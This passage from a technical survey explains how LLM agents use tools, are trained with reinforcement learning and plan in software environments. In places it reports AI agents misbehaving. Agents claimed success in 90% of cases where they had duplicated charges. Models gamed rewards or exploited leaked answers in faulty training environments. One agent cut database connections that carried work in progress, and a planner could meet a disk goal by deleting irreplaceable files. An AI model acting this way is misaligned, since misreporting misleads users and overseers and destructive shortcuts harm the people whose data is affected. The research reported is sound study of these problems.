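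Sometimes the user's words don't determine a query. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 database tasks built around vague requests and missing definitions, such as what "urgent care" means in a particular database. The agent could explore the database, read documentation or question a simulated user, and some tasks required it to change data. GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed 17% of them. That figure is out of date, but the model's weakness is still instructive. It tended to use up resources trying out queries when it could have looked up the definition or asked.

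### Writing to a database or service

When an agent writes data rather than reading it, it may not know whether the change took effect. Suppose it asks a billing service to charge a customer and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, the charge may have gone through and the reply been lost, or the request may still be on its way. If the agent finds the charge in the list of charges, it knows the charge went through. If the charge isn't there, the request may still arrive, and sending another could charge the customer twice.

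Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in this situation. The test used six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and a database, with twelve kinds of deliberate fault over 25,930 attempts. When a charge or other change had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it 0.5% of the time, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, they made the change twice in 56% of attempts. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%, and the agents had no error to react to.

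Better checking can't solve the second of these problems. If an agent always resends a request that was lost, then a request that is merely delayed for long enough will arrive after the agent has resent it, and the action will happen twice. Waiting before resending works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's test, a two-minute wait worked in 99% of attempts when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result only 84% of the time.

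The better solution is to make the action idempotent. The agent attaches a label called an *idempotency key* to the request, and the service carries out at most one request with that label, so the agent can safely resend it. When Li let every service accept such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The rest came from agents that had left the key off the first request or changed it on the second. Small differences in wording can cause such mistakes. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second, useless one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the description called the useless one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description called it a "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

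A layer of transaction software between the agent and its tools can also help. *Atomix* (2026) added one that retries failed calls, removes duplicates and compensates for unwanted effects. At the highest fault rate in a simulated shop, the agent finished 57% of tasks with nothing left over to clean up, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives. Without such a layer, users may never learn that an agent has duplicated something. In Li's test, agents reported success in 90% of the attempts where they had done so.

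Repairing a database requires both reading and writing. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 faulty databases, each in its own container. The agent received a user's complaint and the queries that had become slow or stopped working, and had up to 20 steps to investigate and fix the cause. How well the queries ran afterwards counted for 70% of the score, and the agent's written diagnosis counted for 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 56.24 out of 100, and the other four models that used the same simple harness scored 43 to 45. Two older database diagnosis systems that didn't try repairs before writing their diagnosis scored about 20, even with GPT-6 Astra as their model.

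An agent can read a database's state correctly and still choose a bad way to change it. In one case, an unfinished transaction was blocking other users of a film database while four programs kept sending large updates. GPT-6 Astra found the updates but cut the programs' connections, which the programs kept reopening. After ten steps the database was still slow. A human administrator said the agent should have traced the updates to their source and worked with the people responsible, because cutting connections can destroy work in progress.

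### Simulators

Mind's Eye, an early example from 2022, simulated questions about moving objects in a physics engine and gave the results to a language model before it answered. Agents can now run such experiments themselves, changing one setting at a time and comparing the outcomes. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026), Xia, Weyrich and colleagues connected GPT-4o, now an old model, to a drug manufacturer's crystallisation simulator and asked how to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to 3 °C per hour. In the simulator, the faster rate produced larger crystals, so the agent recommended cooling even faster.

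This answer is more specific, but it may be wrong. Slower cooling usually gives larger crystals, so either this process is unusual or the simulator is wrong about it. The agent also compares only two rates and then recommends going beyond both. Running a real batch would show whether its answer is right.

A simulator can mislead an agent if its model of the system is wrong or if the agent asks it the wrong question. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road, and an agent must work out whether the car can stop before it reaches an obstacle 60 metres away. The driver takes one second to react, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. The braking distance is *v*² / (2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a friction of 0.4, the car needs another 51 metres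 to brake, or 71 in all, so it hits the obstacle.

- Wrong model: the simulator assumes a dry road with a friction of 0.8. It gives a braking distance of 25.5 metres and a total of 45.5, so the car seems safe.
- Wrong question: the simulator has the right friction, but the agent asks only for the braking distance. It correctly returns 51 metres, and again the car seems safe.

Measuring a real braking distance on the wet road would expose only the first error, because in the second case the measurement would match the simulator. To find the second error, the agent has to compare the question it asked the simulator with the task. Running either simulation again, or with greater precision, would only repeat the wrong answer.

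A question can also be based on an impossible assumption. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked models about steel beams under various loads, some heavy enough to make the beam collapse. One requested quantity was the bending force left in the beam after unloading, which doesn't exist if the beam has collapsed. In ten separate questions, they asked only for a physical limit, either a beam's collapse load or the speed at which a spinning disk bursts. Claude Opus 5 calculated all ten limits accurately but rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. On a new set of beams, it rejected all 20 impossible ones when asked only whether the load was possible. The newer Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible beam in the original test. These results suggest that an agent with a simulator should first ask whether the situation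 can occur.

The agent must also decide how precisely to run the simulation. Many simulators divide space into a grid, and a grid that is too coarse gives a wrong answer even if the equations are right. The agent can detect this modelling error without a real measurement by running a finer grid and comparing the results. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) had five AI models from 2025 or earlier choose such settings for 11 physics simulators. With a single guess, the models met the required accuracy 45% to 62% of the time. With up to ten trials and feedback on each, they succeeded 66% to 81% of the time, but typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a simple search program that tried the possible values in order. Sometimes they accepted results from a grid that was still too coarse, and sometimes they chose one that was needlessly fine. Newer models may do better.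 The researchers recommend letting the model call the search program as a tool.

### Where the sorting breaks down

An agent's web searches can reveal private information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. In one example, an agent searches twice for information about a market's traffic growth in 2020, which reveals what the company is investigating. Each query may look harmless, but someone who sees them all can piece together the private facts. Searching doesn't change the search engine's index, but the agent can't undo what outsiders have learned. The risk also depends on the agent's other tools, because without access to the private documents it would have had little to reveal.

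Reading data can cost money. If a data provider charges two dollars per lookup, running the same lookup twice leaves the provider's records unchanged but costs four dollars. Repeating a simulation also adds to the bill when computing time is expensive.

A simulator can be connected to a real machine. *PhysMent* (2026) describes a physics simulator with tools such as `get_position`, which reads the simulated state, and `apply_force`, which changes it. Nothing outside the simulator moves. If an engineer connected `apply_force` to a motor, the agent could injure someone with an identical call, and it couldn't tell from the form of the call whether the force was simulated or real.

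A code interpreter can do the work of all four tools. One line of Python can divide two numbers, fetch a web page, delete a database table or start a simulation. Only the most cautious label fits it, so a developer has to restrict what the code can reach or check each program before it runs.

The four kinds of tool are therefore a poor guide to safety, though they help predict how an answer might be wrong. The distinction between sensing and effecting remains valid if someone applies it to individual calls and first decides which parts of the world count: the records, the money, the machines and what other people know. Repeatability and reversibility depend on the same choice. They are the most useful distinctions in practice because they determine whether an agent can safely try again after a failure, and whether anyone can repair the result if the agent should not have acted.

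## How models learn to use tools

A pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about searching and programming, but that text rarely includes the exact commands that a particular harness accepts. Developers can teach the model through *imitation* (also called supervised fine-tuning), by training it to reproduce examples of good tool use, or through reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in research from prompting to imitation in 2023 and then to reinforcement learning from 2024. They expect practical systems to combine all three methods.

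### Learning from examples

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. They built a text-only browser with about ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. People used it to answer around 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Each step became a training example, with the question and current page as the input and the person's next command as the correct output.

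A model trained this way also copies its demonstrators' weaknesses and is unlikely to do much better than they did. Nakano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. WebGPT then wrote 64 answers to each question and used the second model to pick the best. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. They preferred them to single answers from the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, so much of the final quality came from selecting among many answers.

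Demonstrations are expensive, but Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) needed only a few for each tool in *Toolformer*. They gave these examples to GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They then ran the calls and kept only those whose results helped the model predict the text that followed.

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Here, *L*⁺ is the loss on the following text when the model sees the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss when it sees neither, or when it sees the call without the result, whichever is lower. A call stays in the training text only if

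*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold chosen for each tool. Only the next five tokens count, with weights that fall from 1/3 for the first to 1/15 for the fifth.

One example in "Toolformer" is a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 5% unaided and 90% after it sees a calculator result of 0.29. The loss on that token falls from 3.00 to 0.11. If the other tokens don't change, the weighted loss falls by 0.96, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1. Comparing this with a call that has no result matters because the text "400 / 1400" may itself make the model more likely to predict a percentage.

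The rule measures how much more predictable a call makes the text, which usually but not always matches how useful the call is. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, the percentage of the total they made up, scored −0.02. But a pointless search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, because its result happened to make the next words more predictable.

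After training on the filtered text, Toolformer solved 40.4% of the arithmetic word problems in one test, compared with 14.8% when its tool calls were turned off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. It still did much worse than GPT-3 on factual questions. Schick and colleagues had generated each call separately, so the training text had no examples of one call using another's result. Toolformer therefore could not have worked out how many times larger Brazil's population is than Portugal's, which takes two searches and a division. The method was also inefficient, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

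### Learning to search by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, developers need questions and a way to score the answers, but not examples of how to find those answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to teach small Qwen2.5 models to search a copy of Wikipedia. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout from a model later trained with the same kind of loop. In it, the model is asked when the president who set the precedent of a two-term limit entered office.

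1. The model reasons that it must first find out which president this was. Special markers separate the reasoning from the rest of the text.
2. It writes a search query between another pair of markers. When the closing marker appears, the harness stops the model and runs the query.
3. The harness adds the top three passages to the context. They mention George Washington.
4. The model reasons again, searches for when Washington took office, and receives three more passages.
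5. It writes "April 30, 1789" between a pair of answer markers.
6. A program compares this with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't.

In Search-R1, if the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a message that the action was wrong and lets the model continue. Each rollout has a maximum number of actions. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no extra reward for a good query.

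The finished rollout mixes text the model generated with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues *mask* the retrieved tokens, meaning they leave them out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model doesn't learn to generate those passages itself. The passages stay in the model's context and still influence the tokens it generates next.

The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions for the model with 7 billion parameters.

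| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, without search | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before answering | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 without masking | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 with masking | 43.1% |

Part of the gain over automatic search may come from using a different version of the model. The automatic search ran on a version already trained to follow instructions, and Search-R1 scored 38.5% with that version. Learning when and what to search for was still clearly better than always searching once. The model also searched more often as training went on.

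### From a score to a change in the weights

To turn the final score into changes to the weights, the training program gives each token an *advantage*, *Â*, which says how much better the rollout did than expected. It then moves the weights in the direction

Σₜ *I*ₜ · *Â*ₜ · ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and π is its probability given the question and everything before it. The term ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would most increase this probability. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The mask *I*ₜ is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for retrieved ones. This method, called a *policy gradient*, doesn't require knowing how the search engine works, because the formula only involves the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

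Jin and colleagues mainly used a method called PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. With rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of attempt *i* is

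*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model tries the question about the president four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some programs use a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Rarer successes have more influence, so a single success in eight attempts gets +2.65.

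If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem at the start of training, when a model that doesn't yet know how to call a tool may fail every time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves out groups whose attempts all get the same reward.

GRPO and PPO also limit each update. If the limit is 20%, a token that had a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. In Search-R1, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its rewards collapsed after many steps. The 43.1% in the table came from PPO, and the same model reached 35.0% with GRPO. With the instruction-trained version, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 39.6% compared with 38.5% for PPO.

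### Which of twenty calls mattered

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. Suppose a successful attempt contains twenty searches, one that found the decisive document and nineteen that were useless. All twenty get +1.73. Likewise, nineteen sensible searches in a failed attempt get the same −0.58 as one disastrous search. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the *credit assignment* problem.

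Training works anyway because the errors partly cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the model makes the decisive search in half of its attempts, and succeeds 50% of the time with it and 10% without it. In a large group, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Attempts that include the search have an average advantage of about +0.44, while attempts that include a search that makes no difference average zero. But each attempt gets +1.53 if it succeeds and −0.65 if it fails, so the model needs many attempts before the useful signal stands out. Gathering enough attempts is harder for agents that make thousands of calls, because long rollouts take a lot of time and compute.

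An early remedy was to score the reasoning steps as well as the answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, a second model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have adjusted scores of +1.0, −0.5 and −0.8, their tokens get advantages of −0.3, −1.3 and −0.8. The good first step is still penalized for the later ones, but much less than the second step is.

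This depends on the judge being right about each step. Jin and colleagues avoided learned judges because they require extra computation and because language models are sensitive to the exact form of the reward in large-scale training. A model can also learn to get high scores from the judge without getting better at the task, a form of reward gaming.

Another remedy is to reward tool calls in more detail. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that checking only the final answer is too coarse when a task involves several tools, each with its own inputs. They designed separate rewards for choosing and using tools, and report a 17% improvement over models without this training and 15% over models trained by imitation. A task may have several valid sequences of calls, so such rewards can discourage a good one that the designer didn't think of.

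More recent proposals target long tasks. *ToolVerse* (2026) calculates advantages turn by turn, and *Tev* (2026) adds frequent rewards for progress. In April 2026, Hu and colleagues still listed credit assignment in long tasks as an unsolved problem.

### Learning to use a code interpreter

A code interpreter gives an agent more feedback than a search engine does, because a faulty program often produces an error message. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write and run Python while solving competition mathematics problems.

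The model first learned by imitation, training on written solutions in which code and its output replaced calculations done by hand. Solutions with wrong final answers were discarded. This training taught the model how to call the interpreter. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the harness ran each piece of code in a sandbox and returned the output or the error message. The model received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The interpreter's output was excluded from the training loss, as in Search-R1.

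The AIME, an American mathematics competition, served as the test.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7% | not reported |
| Imitation with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

On the 2024 AIME problems, imitation with code and reinforcement learning without code each raised the score by about 14 points, while the full method raised it by 40. The full method also needed only 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for reinforcement learning without code. Feng and colleagues ran each test 32 times, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these gains are less precise than they look.

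The model's solutions also shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as code replaced long calculations. The model learned to repair its own programs without being given examples. In one case it called a function it had not defined, read the error message and rewrote the program with the definition included. Feng and colleagues did not reward code just for running, partly to avoid reward gaming, since a model could earn such a reward with a trivial program unrelated to the problem.

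### Replacing imitation with examples in the prompt

ReTool's imitation stage needs thousands of prepared solutions. In 2026, Ye and colleagues tried to replace that stage with three examples. They call their method in-context reinforcement learning, although it changes the model's weights. The term usually refers to a model that improves from rewards in its context while its weights stay fixed, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) explains.

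At the start of training, the prompt contains three worked examples of reasoning, searching and answering. The model can copy their form, so some of its attempts succeed and GRPO can reinforce them. The trainers later reduce the examples to two, and finally to none, by which time the model can search without them. A correct answer accounts for 80% of the reward and the right format for 20%.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method averaged 49.1% on five question sets. Ye and colleagues compare this with 38.2% for Search-R1 and 41.8% for ParallelSearch, the best earlier method they list. But their Search-R1 figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues published for the instruction-trained version, and the other version averaged 41.6% on the same five sets. Some of the remaining gain may come from a better search engine, because Ye and colleagues describe using live Google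 results, while Jin and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The comparison with ReTool has a bigger flaw, because Ye and colleagues list ReTool's scores of 67.0% and 49.3% under Qwen3-8B when they are the published results for the older 32-billion-parameter model. Their own method scored 64.1% and 51.7% with Qwen3-8B. That result shows that a small, newer model can learn to use code without an imitation stage, but not that the method is as good as ReTool's, because the two started from different models.

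Accuracy also depended heavily on the schedule for removing the examples. When the trainers went from three examples to two, one and then none, accuracy on one set of questions was 20.8%, but it was 75.4% when they skipped the stage with one example. With that stage included, the model learned to stop searching too early. This sensitivity may be one reason developers still use imitation. For example, *QUEST* (2026) describes a family of open research agents trained by imitation before reinforcement learning.

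### Building places to practise

Training Search-R1 required only one search engine and a large set of questions with known answers. To train an agent for office work or programming, developers need thousands of software environments, each with its own files, tools, tasks and way of checking the result. They can copy such an environment and run many attempts at once, which is much harder with robots. AI agents now do much of the work of building these environments.

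DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, describes its approach in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). One agent generated 1,827 environments for general tasks, each with a set of tools, a task, and a program that solves the task. The program can call the tools and do calculations but can't read the underlying database directly, which guarantees that the task can be solved with the tools alone, as the trained agent must do. For programming tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and other requests from the website GitHub, along with the code changes made in response. Another agent then set up the software so that it would run.

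Agents can learn bad habits from faulty training environments. If a test rejects correct work, training makes correct work less likely, and if a file contains the answer, the agent learns to look for it there. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a series of checks against such problems. One agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, tries everything out and removes traces that would reveal the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. A separate inspector reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to pass without doing the work. The inspector is also a language model, so it may miss loopholes that the trained agent later finds. DeepSeek also turns failures that its employees report into new training tasks.

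A cheaper option is to have a language model simulate the tools. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. Some developers similarly train web agents on pages that a model predicts. *ToolVerse* warns that simulated environments can be inconsistent and handle lasting changes badly. For example, a cancelled order might reappear when the agent checks again. *ToolVerse* instead turns tool descriptions into executable programs. It also maps which tools produce the information that others need, and uses this map to create long tasks. A task might require the agent to search for a flight first because the booking tool needs the flight number.

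### Needless calls

When the reward depends only on the answer, a model has no reason to avoid an unnecessary call. Some rewards even encourage calls. Ye and colleagues, for example, deduct 0.02 out of 1 if the model never searches. By the end of ReTool's training, nearly 98% of the model's solutions contained code. That figure doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that ReTool reduces unnecessary calls, but it doesn't show that the calls were wasteful either, since code may be useful on almost every problem in a hard mathematics competition.

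Toolformer shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a tool call is necessary. On one test of factual knowledge, the model called a tool for 40.3% of the questions and answered 47.8% correctly. When Schick and colleagues made it much more likely to call tools, it did so for 98.1% of the questions and answered 53.5% correctly. Many of the additional calls were probably unnecessary, but overall they helped. Cheng and colleagues' calculator tests give clearer evidence of unnecessary calls, because Qwen3-8B often called the calculator for problems it could solve without it.

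One way to discourage unnecessary tool calls is to subtract a penalty for each call. In the general form given by *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises *R* − *λ* · Cost, where *R* is the reward for the task and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, a correct answer that took 3 calls scores 0.94, and one that took 20 calls scores 0.60. With a penalty of 0.1, a correct answer that needs 12 calls scores −0.2, so the agent would do better to give up at once and score 0.

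GRPO makes the penalty for tool calls harder to set. If all four attempts are correct, three with one call and one with two, a penalty of 0.02 per call gives rewards of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which is small, so the attempt with two calls gets an advantage of −1.73. The extra call counts as heavily as a wrong answer would if the other three attempts were right, and lowering the penalty to 0.002 would not change this. Trainers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division.

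### Faulty tools

Training with tools that are always right rewards a model for believing them. This trust can lead models to repeat false information, as they often did with false search results in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Training a model to distrust tools in general would be no better, because it would then reject correct results.

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, train an agent to judge when its tools are wrong. The tools are programs that estimate how likely it is that a chest X-ray shows a particular condition. The programs make different mistakes, so the best one overall may be wrong about a patient when another is right. The agent can consult several programs before giving its own probability.

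The main reward is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the agent's probability that the patient has the condition, and *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The agent gets an extra 0.1 if it is right when most of the tools are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when most are right. Suppose two of three tools miss a case of pneumonia. If the agent disagrees with them and gives a probability of 80%, its reward is 0.96 + 0.1 = 1.06. If it agrees with them and gives 30%, its reward is 0.51. Either answer can get another 0.1 for using the right format.

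Training also uses more of the cases where some tools are right and others wrong, because the agent learns little about choosing between tools when they all agree. Across seven sets of medical images and questions, the method did better than the individual tools and the other methods Gan and colleagues tested, and accuracy rose by 7.5% on average. But it needs several tools that answer the same question and make different mistakes, so an agent with only one search engine could not use it to detect a false page.

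### Unfamiliar tools

A model can become skilled with one set of tools and still do badly with another. In a test of NVIDIA's Polar system that Lambert cites, the same model fixed far fewer bugs in an unfamiliar harness than in a familiar one. Qian and colleagues say that models trained by imitation in particular struggle with unfamiliar tools, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) argues that training on a fixed set of tools leaves agents fragile.

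Results on new questions can make this problem look smaller than it is. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on two sets of questions and tested it on those and five others. On one of the five, which requires combining several facts, it answered 19.6% of questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for automatic search. The skill carried over to new questions, but the search engine, markers and document collection were the same as in training, so the test can't show whether the model could use a different tool.

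Reinforcement learning in the new harness closed most of the gap in the Polar test. But developers can't train a model on every tool its users might connect. Instead, they mainly train it on thousands of different tools, hoping it will learn to work out how to use a tool from its description. Castellani and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on rollouts with their simulated tools, and the models improved on several tests, including some with real services. They conclude only that the skill "may transfer to some real environments".

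## Planning when the environment is software

A trained policy chooses one action at a time. *Planning* means comparing possible sequences of actions before committing to one, and it works differently in software than in physical space.

A robot that has to cross a warehouse plans a path through continuous space. Nearby positions usually resemble each other. If the robot can stand safely in one spot, it can probably also stand a centimetre to the left. Distance guides the search too. A* (pronounced "A star"), a classic method from 1968, ranks each position *n* by

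*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the length of the path to *n* and *h* is an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, such as the straight line to the goal. Suppose a path reaches a certain shelf after 6 metres, and the goal is another 8 metres away in a straight line. No continuation of that path can be shorter than 14 metres in all. If the planner has already found a route of 13 metres, it can drop every continuation without examining any of them.

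A web agent moves through a *graph*, a set of states joined by actions, where each state includes the page and the records behind it. This graph has no equivalent of straight-line distance for estimating how far the agent is from its goal. Two orders may have almost identical pages, yet the agent can cancel only one because the other has shipped. Much of the state is also hidden from the agent, such as whether another customer is about to buy the last seat.

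Searching for a plan is harder in software because the agent can't use distance to rule out sequences of actions. With five candidate actions at each of five steps, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. A robot's subgoal might be a doorway on the way to the next room, while a software agent's is more often a piece of information or a permission that a later action needs. It is also harder for a software agent to know when to stop. A robot looking for lost keys can track how much floor it hasn't searched, but an agent looking for the cheapest flight can't measure how much of the web is left.

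An advantage of software is that a single action can jump almost anywhere. *Mango* (2026) describes a web agent that uses a site's overall structure to pick promising addresses and goes straight to them. The agent succeeded 5.2 to 17.1 percentage points more often than a version that used tree search.

### The Internet Softbot

The Internet Softbot, which Etzioni and Weld described in 1994, already dealt with most of these problems. Its *effectors*, the commands it used to act, included `ftp` for transferring files and `mail` for sending messages. Its *sensors*, the commands it used to gather information, included `netfind`, which looked up people's e-mail addresses.

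The softbot's planner searched a library of hand-written descriptions called action schemas. Each schema listed an action's preconditions (what had to be true beforehand) and postconditions (what would be true afterwards). For example, `netfind` required a person's name and either their city or their institution, and it supplied their user name and machine. To find the address of a researcher named David McAllester, the softbot could proceed like this:

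1. The planner looks for an action that supplies an e-mail address and finds `netfind`.
2. The softbot has McAllester's name but not his institution, so finding the institution becomes a subgoal.
3. The softbot searches databases of publications for a technical report by McAllester, which gives his institution.
4. It passes the institution to `netfind` and gets the address.

The softbot couldn't complete this plan before acting, because the input for step 4 didn't exist until step 3 had run, so it alternated between planning and acting. If a service was down, it went back and tried another.

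The softbot also had to plan with incomplete information. Many AI and database systems of the time made the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything missing from the system's records as false. Suppose a user asked the softbot to send budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University), and its records listed only one Mitchell there. Under the closed-world assumption, the softbot would treat that person as the only Mitchell at CMU and might send the memos to the wrong one.

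The softbot instead ran `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which listed all the Mitchells there. It then recorded their names and noted that the list was complete, so it never had to repeat the search. If there were several Mitchells, it asked the user to choose. If the user hadn't mentioned CMU, the softbot would have had to search the whole Internet. It first estimated how much work such a search would take, and if it was a lot, it asked the user for more details.

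### What language models changed

Language models removed much of the manual work. Etzioni and Weld's team had to describe every command in a logical language, and users filled in forms that the softbot translated into logic. A language model can read a request and a tool description written in ordinary language, and work out that an address lookup needs an institution. It can also use context in ways the softbot was not built to, for instance to guess that the user means the Mitchell who wrote to them this morning.

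But language models don't have the guarantees of the softbot's planning method, which was *sound* (any plan it produced would achieve the goal) and *complete* (it would find a plan if one existed). Both guarantees depended on assumptions, such as that the schemas were accurate.

Agents still have difficulty knowing when a search is complete. The `finger` command returned a full list, but a search engine returns the pages it ranks highest, and the agent must decide whether to continue. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test of research agents, calls this decision perhaps the most critical skill for such agents. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), which tests whether agents can find every one of a set of planted targets, Gemini 3 Pro's score settled at 22.1% as the number of targets grew. Newer models may do better. Agents also still make guesses in situations where they should ask the user,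 as the longer office tasks in the second version of OSWorld showed.

A plan can achieve its goal and still be a bad plan. Etzioni and Weld gave the example of asking their softbot to bring disk use below 90%, which it could do by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed that the softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and should undo temporary ones, but they had not yet implemented this.

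### Planning by real trial

A software agent can often test an action by taking it and then restoring the earlier state, instead of predicting the result with a world model. The harness saves a snapshot, the agent tries one action or a short series, and a judge scores the outcome. The harness then restores the snapshot so the agent can try an alternative. Repeating this from the most promising states produces a tree of possible continuations, so the method is a form of *tree search*.

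Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied it to working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Their agent used GPT-4o. The search kept a list of states to explore and repeated these steps:

1. It returned to the state with the highest score on the list.
2. GPT-4o judged that state 20 times. Each judgement counted as 1 if the task looked finished, 0.5 if the agent seemed to be on the right track, and 0 otherwise. The average became the state's new score.
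3. If the score was high enough, or the search had explored 20 states, the search stopped and the agent went to the best state it had found.
4. Otherwise, the agent proposed up to five actions, and the states they led to joined the list with their parent's score.

If four judgements are "finished", ten are "on the right track" and six are "failing", the score is (4 + 10 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.45. The score replaces distance in A*, but it is only an opinion, so a low score doesn't prove that a path is useless.

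Search raised the agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a test with 812 tasks, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images. Searching could take up to 20 times as many model calls. On 200 of the visual tasks, the success rate was 24.5% without search, 37.0% with search and GPT-4o as the judge, and 43.5% with search and the test's own success check as the judge. A better judge would therefore have helped even with the same search method.

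Koh and colleagues had no snapshots, so to return to a state they reset the website and repeated every action that led there. They did not rely on the browser's back button because it can lose text that the agent has typed. Repeating actions becomes slow in long tasks, since returning once to each state along a 20-step path takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 repeated actions. *OS-Wizard* (2026) reduces this repetition by saving snapshots of only the top fifth of states, ranked to favour those near the start and those that follow a large change on the screen.

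A snapshot has to cover both the files and the memory of running programs. If only the files are restored, a program may keep using data from a file that no longer exists. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of restoring a state during programming tasks. Repeating earlier actions took about 14 seconds on average, including restarting the agent. Two systems that restore a whole virtual machine took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The paper's own system, also called DeltaBox, took 1.86 milliseconds because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. Saving and restoring made up over 40% of the running time with the two virtual-machine systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

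*TClone* (2026) extends fast copying to a live desktop, so that an agent can try actions on a copy of the user's machine.

### Gains and costs of tree search

Later systems scored much higher, but tree search accounts for only part of the improvement. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o. They also built up their agent one feature at a time on a smaller set of 155 tasks:

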